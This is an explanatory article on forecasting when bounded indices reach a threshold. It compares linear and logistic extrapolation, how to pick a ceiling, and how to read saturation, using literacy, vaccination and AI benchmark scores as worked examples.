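# Linear and sigmoid extrapolations of a bounded index, and how to test a predicted plateau

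## The problem: a straight line, a ceiling and a date

A bounded index is a measure that by definition cannot go above (or below) a fixed value. The adult literacy rate is one example. It is the percentage of people aged 15 and over who can read and write a simple sentence about their daily life, so it must fall between 0 and 100. Many rich countries came close to 100 by the late twentieth century, according to Our World in Data's *Literacy rates* (2026), and have tracked the rate less regularly since, because it barely changes. Vaccination coverage, the percentage of infants who have had a given vaccine, has the same bounds, as does a pupil's or an AI system's score on a test marked out of 100.

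Forecasters often want to predict the year in which such an index will reach a given level. For example, they may want to know when measles vaccination will reach the 95% needed to prevent outbreaks, or when AI systems will correctly answer nine in ten questions on an exam they now mostly fail. The simplest method is linear extrapolation, which fits a straight line to past readings and extends it forward. But a rising line will eventually pass the highest value the index can take.

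World adult literacy, for example, rose from 86.98% in 2020 to 87.74% in 2024, according to the World Bank's *Literacy Rate, Adult Total for the World* (2025). A least-squares line through the five yearly readings climbs about 0.19 points a year. It reaches a plausible 88.9% in 2030, but it also reaches 100% in about 2088 and rises above 102% in 2100, although a literacy rate cannot exceed 100%. An S-shaped curve that levels off at 100%, fitted to the same readings, is within a tenth of a point of the line in 2030 but reaches only about 95.6% in 2088. The line passes 95% in 2062 and the curve in 2080.

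Neither date is reliable, because five readings cannot support a forecast that long. But it is common for two curves to agree wherever there are data and still reach the same threshold decades apart.

### The line and the logistic curve

A straight line adds the same amount in every period. Its two parameters, a starting level and a slope, set no limit on its growth. *Growth Models*, a chapter from a forecasting course, classifies linear forecasts as unbounded and logistic forecasts as bounded by a "saturation level".

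A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that speeds up, then slows towards a ceiling. The commonest is the logistic curve, which the Belgian mathematician Pierre François Verhulst devised in the 1830s to describe a population growing into limited resources:

y = L / (1 + exp(−k(t − t0)))

Here y is the index and t is time. L is the ceiling, or asymptote, which the curve approaches but never passes. The midpoint, t0, is when the curve reaches half of L. The rate, k, sets how fast the curve rises. The climb from 10% to 90% of L takes about 4.4/k, or nearly nine years when k = 0.5 per year. Changing L stretches the curve vertically, changing k stretches it in time, and changing t0 shifts it earlier or later.

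The logistic curve's speed is k × y × (1 − y/L), the rate k times the level y already reached times the share of the ceiling L still to go. Early on, that share is close to 1, so speed is nearly proportional to the level and growth is nearly exponential. Around the middle, the rising level and the shrinking share offset each other, and growth is close to linear, at about kL/4 per unit of time. Late on, the level hardly changes, so speed depends mainly on the gap to the ceiling, which shrinks by a nearly constant fraction in each period. Growth stops accelerating and starts to slow at the inflection point, which in the logistic curve falls exactly at t0, when the level is half the ceiling.

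Other sigmoids can grow fastest at points away from the midpoint. The documentation of IFs, the International Futures forecasting model, describes school enrolment rates as S-shaped between 0 and 100%, with the fastest growth "usually at the middle of the range or slightly above it". The logistic curve's symmetry is therefore an assumption that may not hold for real series.

The logit makes the logistic curve much easier to handle. If p = y/L is the share of the ceiling reached, the odds are p/(1 − p) and the logit is their natural logarithm, ln(p/(1 − p)). The logit of a logistic curve is k(t − t0), a straight line in time with slope k, so logistic growth multiplies the odds by a constant factor each period. Suppose the odds double every year, starting from even. The index then goes from 50% of its ceiling to 67%, 80%, 89% and 94%, with yearly gains of about 17, 13, 9 and 5 points. The logit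 rises by the same amount each year, and the slowdown appears only when it is converted back to percentages.

This is also why equal gains in points can be very unequal in logits. Going from 89% to 99% covers about six times the logit distance of going from 50% to 60%, so at a constant k it takes about six times as long. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), which predicts AI models' scores on tests they have not yet taken, also uses the logit transformation, because scores bunch up near the ceiling on easy tests and near the floor on hard ones, and the logit spreads them apart at both ends.

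### Why the line can work for years and then fail

A rising straight line will eventually exceed the maximum of a bounded index, so it must fail in the long run, but it may still be a good forecast for next year.

At the inflection point a logistic curve has no curvature at all. Its departure from the tangent there (the straight line that touches the curve and shares its slope) grows at first only with the cube of the time elapsed, which means very slowly. With L = 100, the tangent at the midpoint is y = 50 + 25k(t − t0), and it compares with the curve as follows:

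| Logistic curve | Tangent at the same moment | Overshoot, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60.1 | 0.1 |
| 70 | 71.2 | 1.2 |
| 75 | 77.5 | 2.5 |
| 80 | 84.7 | 4.7 |
| 88 | 100 | 12 |
| 95 | 123.6 | 28.6 |

On most real series, an error of one point at a level of 70 would be indistinguishable from noise. But when the tangent reaches 100, the curve is only at 88. A line chosen to fit the whole middle stretch stays closer to the curve there than the tangent does. The line joining the curve's points at 20 and 80, for example, is never more than 1.7 points from the curve between them.

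The same pattern appears in models of the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. *Linear vs. Logistic Probability Models* (von Hippel, 2015) gives a rule of thumb that linear and logistic models fit about equally well for probabilities between 0.20 and 0.80, because the log odds are almost a linear function of the probability in that range. The linear model is also easier to interpret. Close to 0 or 1, however, it breaks down and can predict probabilities below 0 or above 1.

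Battey, Cox and Jackson (2019), in *On the linear in probability model for binary data*, fitted a linear model to whether 9,043 young Americans had enrolled in a four-year college. Depending on how they filled in missing data, between 377 and 453 of the fitted probabilities were below 0 or above 1, almost all of them for people with very low or very high scores on an aptitude test. Yet the relative sizes of the estimated effects closely matched those from a logistic model. They recommend counting the out-of-range values as a routine check, and note that the logistic form can apply over a wide range of future conditions, whereas the bounds prevent the linear form from doing so.

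A line fits readings between 20 and 80 about as well as a logistic curve does. This is a slightly bigger problem for a forecaster than for someone analysing a survey, because the forecaster's threshold is often 90 or 95, where the line and the curve disagree. In that case, a good fit to the readings is no evidence that the index will reach the threshold on the date the line predicts.

The line can also give a later date than the curve. The tangent to the same logistic curve at 20 reaches 50 when the curve is already at 62, and it reaches 95 after the curve does. A forecaster who draws a line through the accelerating part of a sigmoid will therefore underestimate the index for a long time.

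A line can give a better short-range forecast than a logistic curve because it doesn't require an estimate of the ceiling, L. Early readings contain little information about L, as John D. Cook found by simulation in *Trying to fit a logistic curve* (2025), and if the estimate is badly wrong, next year's forecast may be too.

The JMP, through which the World Health Organization and UNICEF monitor water and sanitation, deliberately uses a straight line with a ceiling to estimate the share of each country's people with access to services. Under its 2017 methodology, it extends the line two years beyond the latest data and sets any result above 100% to 100%. It then holds the estimate flat for up to four years, or indefinitely if the estimate is at least 99.5%. An expert meeting in 2015 had considered logistic regression and other nonlinear methods. The programme kept the line because many countries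 had too few data points for more complex methods, and because the nonlinear methods had limited ability to extrapolate even a few years.

That seems right for a two-year horizon. For a long one, the cap at 100% helps less than it appears to, because it removes impossible values without changing the predicted dates. A capped line reaches 95% on the same day as an uncapped one.

### Three claims about a ceiling

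People arguing about whether a trend will level off tend to conflate three claims: that the index has a maximum, that growth will slow as the index nears that maximum, and that growth will stop at a plateau below the maximum.

A bounded index has a maximum by definition. Literacy, for example, cannot exceed 100%. But the maximum alone is not enough to predict when the index will get close to it, or whether it ever will.

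The claim that growth will slow before the ceiling is a forecast, though usually a good one. An index could in principle rise at a steady pace to 100 and then stop, as the JMP's capped line does. Most indices bend earlier because the last cases tend to be harder than the ones before. AI tests show this mechanism fairly clearly. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) start by assuming that a model's score rises roughly linearly with its capability, except where the test is so easy or so hard that the score sits at 100% or 0%. They expect the corners of this line to be rounded in practice, so they use a sigmoid. A separate parameter for each test sets the sigmoid's steepness and reflects how widely the questions differ in difficulty. If all the questions were about equally hard, scores would rise from near 0 to near 100 over a small gain in capability, with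 little warning of a slowdown, whereas a wide mix of questions produces a long, gentle bend.

The timing of a slowdown can be uncertain even when the slowdown itself is nearly certain. Scott Alexander's essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* collects forecasts that got the shape of a curve right but its timing wrong. One example is the United Nations' projections for countries with falling birth rates. A birth rate cannot go below zero, so the decline must eventually flatten out. The projections repeatedly showed it about to flatten, but the rates kept falling at the same pace.

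That growth will stop at a plateau below the maximum is a much stronger forecast, and it needs evidence of its own. Sometimes there is some. In 2025, 85% of the world's infants completed the three-dose course against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis, and global coverage has stayed within the same narrow range since 2009, according to UNICEF's *Global childhood immunization coverage inches forward despite conflict and hesitancy* (2026). That is a long flat stretch, 15 points short of the maximum. But conflict, poverty, weak funding and hesitancy hold coverage down, and any of these can change. Sudan, in the middle of a war, raised its coverage with the first dose by 35 points in a single year. (On a test, the obstacle can lie in the index itself, since faulty questions can make the maximum unattainable in practice.)

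In other cases the plateau is an assumption. Some projections of higher education stop at 90% of each generation, a limit that Barakat and Shields (2019), in *Just Another Level?*, call ad hoc and "clearly unsatisfactory". They compared the spread of primary, secondary and higher education across 185 countries from 1950 to 2015. A sigmoid rising from zero to universal participation fitted higher education as well as the lower levels, though with slower growth, and they found no prima facie evidence of a ceiling well below 100%. This is a good reason to drop the 90% cap as a default. It is a weaker reason to expect universal higher education, because in roughly half of all countries fewer than one young person in five had gone beyond secondary school. Series that low on the curve would look much the same with a ceiling of 80% as with one of 100%.

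A bounded index can't keep rising in a straight line forever, but this doesn't support the claim that it will stop rising before 90. People easily move from the first claim to the second.

Anyone who forecasts such an index therefore has three questions to answer. The first is whether to extend the trend with a line or a sigmoid, and what ceiling a sigmoid should have. The second is when the chosen curve reaches the threshold of interest, called the crossing date, and how far that date moves if the choice of curve was wrong. The third is what later reading would show that the forecast was mistaken. In the literacy example, the line and the sigmoid do not differ by a full percentage point until the early 2050s, so a forecaster who prefers one of them today may wait a quarter of a century for a reading that could show whether that choice was right.

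## Establishing the ceiling and the scale before fitting

Fitting a logistic curve requires a value for its ceiling, L, and the readings are often not enough to estimate it well. So a forecaster should find out how high the index can go before fitting anything.

The definitional maximum is the highest value the index's definition allows, such as 100% on a test. The effective ceiling is the highest value attainable in practice, which may be lower, for example if some answers in the test's key are wrong. The asymptote of a fitted curve is just the value of L that brings the curve closest to the readings, so it can be above 100% or below a score already achieved.

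The definitional maximum is certain but may be too high. Estimating the effective ceiling requires inspecting the items. The fitted asymptote requires no extra work, but it is the least reliable of the three until the series has clearly bent.

### Faulty items

SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark that AI companies used widely from 2024, shows how much faulty items can matter. It has 500 problems from open-source Python projects. For each problem, an AI model gets the code and a description of a bug, and writes a fix. The model solves the problem if its fix passes a set of hidden tests.

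By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. Some hidden tests were too narrow and failed correct fixes. One of these required a function name that the description never mentioned. Other tests checked for features that the description had not asked for.

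Of the 138 problems, 59.4% is 82, or 16.4% of the whole test. If no model could solve those 82, the effective ceiling would be 83.6%, and the best score of 80.9% would be 97% of that ceiling. The choice of ceiling also changes the apparent speed of progress. The logit rose by 0.35 in those six months with a ceiling of 100%, but by 1.25, about three and a half times as much, with a ceiling of 83.6%.

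But Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% in April 2026, so 83.6% was not a hard limit. The model left only about 30 problems unsolved, which means it must have passed at least 50 of the 82 faulty ones. OpenAI had called these problems "extremely difficult or impossible", but only the impossible ones limit the maximum score.

One way to pass a faulty problem is to remember the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning drew on knowledge of the software's release notes to identify a parameter that the hidden tests required and the description did not. Every leading model that OpenAI checked could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem details. So the ceiling for programming skill alone may be near 84%, while the ceiling for skill plus memory is higher. (Mythos's score could also reflect good guesses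 about what the tests wanted, or an audit that was too harsh.)

The research group Epoch AI had earlier estimated a lower error rate of 5–10%, which would suggest a ceiling of 90–95%. Its page on the test, *SWE-bench Verified*, gives this estimate but now carries the label "Flawed". The error rate doesn't translate directly into a ceiling, because Epoch AI counts ambiguous tasks as errors, along with incorrect and impossible ones, and a model can pass an ambiguous task by picking the right interpretation.

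The audit is therefore better treated as a lower bound on the ceiling, which is at least 83.6% if every sound problem is solvable. Any score a model has achieved is also a lower bound, so after April 2026 it made no sense to fit this test with an L below 93.9%. A forecaster who can't narrow the range for L further should fit the curve at both ends and report both dates.

### A ceiling set by hand

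RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks from the evaluation organisation METR, does not define a maximum score. METR's reference solution scores 1.0, and better solutions score higher.

AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), a supplement to a scenario of very rapid AI progress, predicted when AI systems would reach a score of 1.5, which it estimated was about what the best human could score with eight hours per task. It set a ceiling of 2.0 for a logistic curve, and the fitted curve reached 1.5 in 2026.

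*A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, refitted the curve with the ceiling free to vary. The new fit implied that the score was already near its maximum. The blogger did not believe this result, but offered it as evidence that the data could not determine the ceiling. AI 2027 had reported that changing the ceiling made little difference, but had tested only values from 1.75 to 2.25. As titotal pointed out, a curve with a ceiling of 1.4 would never reach 1.5.

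The authors replied that a fit with a ceiling of 0.5 deserved no weight, because reference solutions already reach 1.0 and there was reason to think much higher scores were possible. They agreed that 2.0 was a guess, but thought a fit with a guessed ceiling was better than no fit.

They were right to reject 0.5. An achieved score beats a fitted asymptote, and AI systems had themselves passed 0.5 by the time forecasters answered a survey about progress in 2025, when the best score was 0.60 according to Epoch AI. But titotal was right about the range of ceilings. Suppose the score is 0.6 and several logistic curves all match its current speed. The time they take to reach 1.5 depends on the ceiling as follows:

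| Ceiling | Time to reach 1.5, compared with a ceiling of 2.0 |
|---|---|
| 2.25 | 8% shorter |
| 1.75 | 18% longer |
| 1.6 | 48% longer |
| 1.55 | 74% longer |
| 1.5 or lower | never |

The choice of ceiling makes little difference within the tested range but a large difference just below it. The reference solutions show that the ceiling is at least 1.0, so it could still be 1.4. The score of 1.5 for a human working eight hours is an estimate. If it is right, the ceiling is at least 1.5 and probably higher, because a human record need not be the limit, as Epoch AI points out about optimisation problems in general.

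It was reasonable to set the ceiling by hand, but too confident to consider only values above the threshold of 1.5. Giving some probability to lower ceilings would have allowed for the possibility that the score never reaches 1.5.

The dispute had little effect on AI 2027's published dates, because its simulation did not use the logistic fit. The forecasters set the date ranges by judgement. One gave an 80% range from September 2025 to January 2031, and the other from August 2025 to November 2026. On the forecasting site Metaculus (2025), the median forecast from 13 people was March 2027.

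### Why test scores bend

A test score can follow a sigmoid even when the ability behind it rises in a straight line. Suppose every question has a difficulty, and a model answers correctly whenever its ability is higher than that. The score is then the share of questions whose difficulty lies below the model's ability. If the difficulties follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s, a model with ability a gets

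score = Φ((a − m) / s)

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve, the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given point. If ability rises by a constant g each year and reaches the mean difficulty at time t0, the score at time t is Φ(g(t − t0) / s), which is a sigmoid.

For example, a model line that starts two standard deviations below the average question and improves by half a standard deviation a year would have yearly scores of 2%, 7%, 16%, 31%, 50%, 69%, 84%, 93% and 98%. The gain peaks at 19 points a year and falls to 4, although ability rises by the same amount every year. The gains shrink because fewer questions remain just above the model's level.

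Real models miss some easy questions and get some hard ones right. This makes the sigmoid wider without changing its shape. If the randomness is also bell-shaped, with standard deviation u, then √(s² + u²) replaces s in the formula.

With a suitable rate, a logistic curve stays within one percentage point of the cumulative bell curve. But the logistic has longer tails and takes about 35% longer to go from 90% to 99%, so the choice between them matters for forecasting when a score will reach 99%.

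The bell shape is only an assumption. If a test has many easy questions, many very hard ones and few in between, scores will rise, flatten and then rise again. A test with too few hard questions, such as METR's time-horizon tasks, which include too few long ones, gives little information about the strongest models.

A flattening score may reflect a slowdown in ability or a shortage of questions at the right level, and you can't tell which from one test's scores alone. Stanford HAI, a university AI institute, reported that the best accuracy on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, rose by only 0.1 percentage points in 2022, from 91% the year before. It found similarly small gains on most of the tests it tracked. These small gains were a poor guide to AI progress over the following years.

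If ability grows steadily and question difficulties are spread symmetrically, the score follows a symmetric sigmoid. So if the climb from 50% to 90% takes much longer than the climb from 10% to 50%, growth in ability may have slowed. This is only weak evidence, because a long tail of very hard or faulty questions would have the same effect.

### Logits and latent scores

The score follows a curve even when ability grows linearly, which is a reason to change the scale. The simplest way is to plot the logit of the score, which turns a logistic curve into a straight line if the ceiling, L, is correct. If L is too low, later scores may exceed it, and their logits are undefined.

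The logit also magnifies noise near the ceiling. On a 500-question test with a ceiling of 100%, one more correct answer raises the logit by about 0.008 when the score is 50%, and by about 0.2 when it is 99%. Ordinary least squares gives both logits equal weight, so a few lucky answers near the ceiling can tilt the fitted line.

Another approach is to estimate ability from many tests at once. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this with the sigmoid model that Ho and colleagues developed:

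score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α is the steepness of the test's curve. The fitting procedure estimates these values for all models and tests together. A model that scores 98% on an old test and 20% on a new one gets its place on the scale mainly from the new one. The scale has no maximum, so a straight line on it doesn't have to fail the way a line through percentages does when it passes 100%.

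The frontier of the ECI has been close to straight. Epoch AI fitted lines to the models that set a new record on release, using data from 1 September 2026. The index rose by about 6 points a year for models without built-in reasoning, and by about 14 points a year for the reasoning models that began to appear in September 2024. The second line, extended to the start of 2027, reaches 170, with a 90% prediction interval of 166 to 176 for the next record-setting model.

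The ECI supports the view that scores on SWE-bench Verified flattened because of the test itself. The ECI's frontier rose from 150.0 to 156.2 between August 2025 and February 2026, a rate of just over 12 points a year, which is not far below the trend. Around the same time, the best score on SWE-bench Verified gained only six points.

A fairly strong objection is that no scale is privileged. The ECI's units are a convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Its spacing is also partly a convention, because it depends on the assumption that every test follows a logistic curve. If someone replaced each capability C with its exponential and changed the curves to match, the new model would predict the same test scores, so no score could show which version was correct. The linear trend, however, would become exponential.

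This undermines claims that AI ability itself is growing "linearly" or has "doubled", but it matters less for forecasts of when a score will cross a threshold. A forecaster can use any scale on which past scores form a straight line, extend the line, and convert the result back into the threshold's units. The straight-line fit is a practical reason to choose that scale, even if the scale doesn't measure real amounts of ability.

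The change from 6 to 14 points a year may be partly an artefact too, because many of the tests introduced since 2024 concentrate on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strongest. Epoch AI found a similar break in some other measures, so the acceleration is probably real to some degree, but its size depends on the mix of tests.

### Composite indexes

Many published indexes average several bounded scores. If the components reach their ceilings at different times, the average can rise almost linearly for years even though every component follows a sigmoid.

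Consider five tests, each with a logistic curve that takes 4.4 years to climb from 10% to 90%. Their midpoints are three years apart, in years 0, 3, 6, 9 and 12. The average score develops like this:

| Year | Average score | Gain over three years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.0 | |
| 3 | 30.1 | 19.0 |
| 6 | 50.0 | 20.0 |
| 9 | 69.9 | 20.0 |
| 12 | 89.0 | 19.0 |
| 15 | 99.0 | 10.0 |
| 18 | 99.9 | 0.9 |

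A line through the first five readings fits almost perfectly and predicts about 109 for year 15. The coming plateau is much easier to see in the components than in the average, because by year 12 four of the five tests are above 95% and only one can still rise much. So a forecaster should plot the components and count how many can still rise before extending a composite.

The averaging rule also affects the scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) recalculates the AGI score, which averages an AI system's results in ten abilities, such as mathematics and memory. With the ordinary arithmetic mean, the score rises from 27% for GPT-4 to 58% for GPT-5. With the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten results and takes the tenth root, it rises from 0% to 16%. With the harmonic mean, which weak areas lower even further, it is 0% for both.

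Fourati argues that the arithmetic mean exaggerates progress because strength in one area can hide a complete failure in another. He prefers averaging over the whole range of means from harmonic to arithmetic, which gives 7% and 24%.

The criticism is fair, but the stricter rules have their own problem. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, and a single zero makes a geometric mean zero. To avoid this, Fourati replaced zeros with one in a million, which gave GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. That result depends heavily on the arbitrary replacement value. One in a hundred would have given about 39%, and one in a billion about 8%.

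The rules also imply different paths to the same maximum. Fourati considers a hypothetical system that matches GPT-5 except that it scores 30% on memory storage. Its arithmetic mean would be only 3 points higher, at 61%, but its geometric mean would rise from 16% to about 55%. A geometric index can stay low for years and then jump when its weakest component improves, so a line fitted to its early readings would be of very little use.

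### Saturation and stagnation

People often call a test "saturated" without saying whether its scores have hit a ceiling or have only stopped rising. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026, ICML) defines a test as saturated if its top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are approaching the highest level the test appears to allow. It defines a test as stagnated if only the first condition holds.

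The distinction matters for a plateau forecast because stagnation can end. In slides about the study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the example of ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract visual puzzles on which models clustered below the ceiling until a new kind of model surpassed that level. A sigmoid fitted during the flat period could easily have put L too low, at the level where the models had clustered.

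Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the gap's standard error. Their index is exp(−R²), where R is that ratio, so it is close to 1 when the gap is small relative to its standard error. Of 60 widely used tests of language models, 29 scored at least 0.7, which they class as high saturation. Among tests less than two years old, 43% were highly saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old.

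Keeping the test questions private did not seem to help, and neither did asking for open-ended answers instead of multiple choice. The number of citations made no significant difference after controlling for the test's age. Tests written by experts held up somewhat better than crowdsourced ones of similar age. In a regression that included all these factors, age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors.

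Some of these findings are weaker than they look. Only four of the 60 tests were private, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit of keeping tests private. The simple trend with age was not statistically significant. The link between the number of questions and saturation is partly built into the index, because more questions reduce the standard error, which lowers the saturation score.

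The count of 29 also depends on how the researchers calculated the noise. They used the square root of the number of questions to stop huge tests from dominating, so a 500-question test counts as if it had about 22. At scores around 80%, such a test would be highly saturated if the top five models were within about 7 points of each other. If the calculation used the full 500 questions, they would have to be within about 1.5 points. When the researchers checked this choice, the ranking of tests hardly changed, but only 18% of the tests stayed in the same category.

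The bigger limitation for a forecaster is that the index does not test the second condition. It uses the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling, so five models bunched at 40% can look as saturated as five bunched at 98%. The researchers acknowledge that a cluster at a low level doesn't mean models have mastered the task. A high value on the index is therefore a reason to inspect the unsolved questions, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified, before using the current best score as L.

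## Fitting both curves and reading off the crossing date

A forecaster who has a value for L, or a range of values, can fit both curves by ordinary regression and calculate when each reaches the threshold. The dates also depend on which readings the forecaster includes.

### Choosing the readings

To forecast when the best AI system will reach 90% on a test, it makes sense to fit the curve only to record-setting scores. Including every model would add many small, cheap ones, which would usually lower the curve and make the predicted crossing date later. A forecast for the typical system needs all the scores.

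A record is the highest of several noisy scores, so it usually contains some luck, and more luck when more systems compete. Suppose two models take a test in 2020 and forty take it in 2025. If all the models are equally good and each score has a standard error of 2 points, the 2025 record will on average be about 3 points higher than the 2020 record.

Keeping only the record-setters also hides stalls. If the best score reaches 64 in January 2025 and stays there for two years, the list of record-setters ends in January 2025. A line through it rises as steeply as before and misses the two flat years, which matter when looking for a plateau. One remedy is to use the best score so far at fixed dates, such as every 1 January, so that a stall appears as repeated values.

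### The two fits

For the line y = a + bt, least squares picks the a and b that minimise the sum of the squared gaps between the readings and the line. If t̄ and ȳ are the average time and the average reading, then

b = Σ(t − t̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(t − t̄)²

a = ȳ − b t̄

The same formulas fit a logistic curve with a fixed L if we first divide each reading by L and take the logit. The line fitted to the logits has slope k and crosses zero at t0, because the logit is zero at half the ceiling.

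This procedure minimises errors in logits, but the forecaster probably cares about errors in points. An error of one point changes the logit by about L / (y(L − y)), so errors in readings near 0 or L affect the fit more. If the noise in points is about the same at all levels of the index, weighting each reading by the square of y(L − y) roughly corrects for this.

The alternative is to fit the S-shaped curve to the original readings. Lee, Lu and Horng explored this in *Technological forecasting with nonlinear models* (1992), using data on how far a new technology has replaced an old one. They describe models that become linear after a transformation as quite useful for short-term forecasts. Their direct fits also allow for dependence between readings, which matters because a series above its trend this year will often be above it next year too.

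If L is free, the logit method no longer works in one step, because the logits depend on L. A forecaster can try many values of L, run the logit regression for each, and keep the one with the smallest squared error, measured in index points because each L gives a different logit scale. Alternatively, software can adjust L, k and t0 together, improving an initial guess step by step. Either way, the fit has three parameters where the line has two, and the estimate of L can be poor. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, found that standard methods tend to underestimate L.

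### The crossing formulas

Let c be the threshold. The line reaches it at

t = (c − a) / b

For the logistic, the logit of c/L must equal k(t − t0), which gives

t = t0 + (1/k) ln(c / (L − c))

If c is at or above L, the logarithm is undefined and there is no crossing date. So a forecaster who fixes L at 85 assumes that the index will never reach 90, whatever the readings are.

The choice of curve matters more when the threshold is near the ceiling. Raising the threshold c by one point delays the crossing date by 1/b on the line and by about L / (k c (L − c)) on the logistic, where the delay grows without limit as c approaches L.

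### Six invented readings

This example uses an invented index whose maximum is 100 by definition. On 1 January of each year from 2020 to 2025, it stood at 20, 27, 35, 45, 54 and 64.

The line starts at 18.6 and rises 8.89 points a year. With L = 100, the six logits are −1.39, −0.99, −0.62, −0.20, 0.16 and 0.58. They rise about 0.39 a year, so k = 0.391, and they cross zero at 2023.55. The logistic therefore reaches 90 at 2023.55 + ln(9)/0.391, or about 2029.2. With L = 80, the same steps give k = 0.490 and t0 = 2022.38.

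| | Line | Logistic, L = 100 | Logistic, L = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared errors | 5.1 | 0.4 | 6.6 |
| Largest miss, in points | 1.4 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Reaches 70 | 2025.8 | 2025.7 | 2026.4 |
| Reaches 75 | 2026.3 | 2026.4 | 2027.9 |
| Reaches 79 | 2026.8 | 2026.9 | 2031.3 |
| Reaches 90 | 2028.0 | 2029.2 | never |
| Reaches 95 | 2028.6 | 2031.1 | never |
| Reaches 99 | 2029.0 | 2035.3 | never |

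All three curves reach 70 within about eight months of each other. The logistic with L = 80 reaches 79, one point below its ceiling, more than four years after the other two. The line and the logistic with L = 100 reach 90 about a year apart, 95 two and a half years apart, and 99 more than six years apart. The line always gains a point in about six weeks, while the logistic with L = 100 takes about three and a half months to gain a point at 90 and more than two and a half years at 99.

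The line and the logistic with L = 80 fit the past data about equally well, and both are within 1.4 points of every reading. The line reaches 90 in January 2028, but the logistic never does.

The fitting method matters much less here. With L = 80, fitting the curve directly in points instead of logits lowers its squared error from 6.6 to about 6.1 and makes it reach 70 about three weeks later. With L = 100, the two fits are almost identical.

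Leaving L free gives a ceiling of about 102, a squared error of 0.38 and a crossing date for 90 of about 2028.9. Compared with fixing L at 100, the third parameter lowers the squared error by 0.02 and moves the date by about three months. The index cannot exceed 100, so a forecaster who knows this maximum should go back to L = 100.

### The AGI score

The artificial general intelligence (AGI) score has only two published readings, but people have already used it to predict when AGI will arrive. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The score covers ten abilities, each worth up to 10 points and measured with tests adapted from those for human cognition, so 100 means AGI by this definition.

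| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Points GPT-5 missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 7 |
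| Total | 27 | 57 | 43 |

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025. A line through their totals on those dates rises about 12.5 points a year and reaches 95 around August 2028. A logistic curve with L = 100 through the same two points has k = 0.53 and reaches 95 around August 2030.

In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Adam Khoja, who helped write the definition, gives a 50% chance that a company will have publicly released a model scoring above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. The line's crossing date is a few months before his 50% date, and the logistic's is a few months before his 80% date.

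The agreement is mostly a coincidence, because Khoja didn't fit a curve. He and Hiscott went through the abilities on which GPT-5 lost points and asked whether improving each would take ordinary research and engineering, a "standard breakthrough" on the scale of the first reasoning models, or a paradigm shift on the scale of the pretrained Transformer, the design behind modern language models.

They expect ordinary engineering to close nearly all the gaps. In visual reasoning, GPT-4o scored 43.8% on part of a spatial test called SPACE and GPT-5 scored 70.8%, against a human average of 88.9%. On MindCube, a test of spatial memory, the two models scored 38.8% and 59.7%. Models also score 15 to 40 points higher on a visual IQ test when they get the puzzles as text, which suggests that much of the remaining weakness in reasoning is a weakness in perception. They think the large companies have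 made hearing a low priority, and a start-up's voice models were already well ahead. GPT-5 gave false answers to more than 30% of the questions on a factual test, but they think this problem is solvable too, because Anthropic's models gave them much less often.

This argument is weakest on intuitive physics, where the best models were only slightly better than chance at judging whether a video was physically plausible. Khoja and Hiscott expect general progress to raise this score along with the others, but they had no upward trend to support that expectation.

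Long-term memory storage is the exception. A model's weights are frozen after training, so the model starts each session without having learned anything from the last. Khoja and Hiscott think fixing this needs a breakthrough, though probably not a paradigm shift.

The forecast depends heavily on that breakthrough. A model with no long-term memory storage can score at most 90, and one needs more than half of the ten memory points to score above 95. Khoja's numbers therefore imply at least a 50% chance that a public model will earn that many by the end of 2028, and at least an 80% chance by the end of 2030. If the breakthrough comes, the total could jump by several points in a single release, a path that neither a line nor a logistic curve describes.

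Hendrycks and colleagues warn of the same case in their own index. A system could score 90 and still have a kind of "amnesia" that severely limits its use, so they recommend publishing all ten results alongside the total.

### What two readings cannot show

Any curve with two adjustable parameters can pass exactly through two suitable points. The line and the logistic both have a squared error of zero here, so we can't use the error to choose between them. Two readings are also too few to tell whether progress was steady or came in one jump between the two releases, or how noisy the scores are.

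Scoring involves judgement, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect different graders to give different scores, which would change the crossing dates. Fourati, for example, used 58 for GPT-5 instead of 57, which makes the line's crossing date about two months earlier and the logistic's nearly three months earlier. If GPT-4 should have scored 30 and GPT-5 54, the line would reach 95 in September 2029 and the logistic in March 2032. If they should have scored 24 and 60, the dates would be December 2027 and July 2029.

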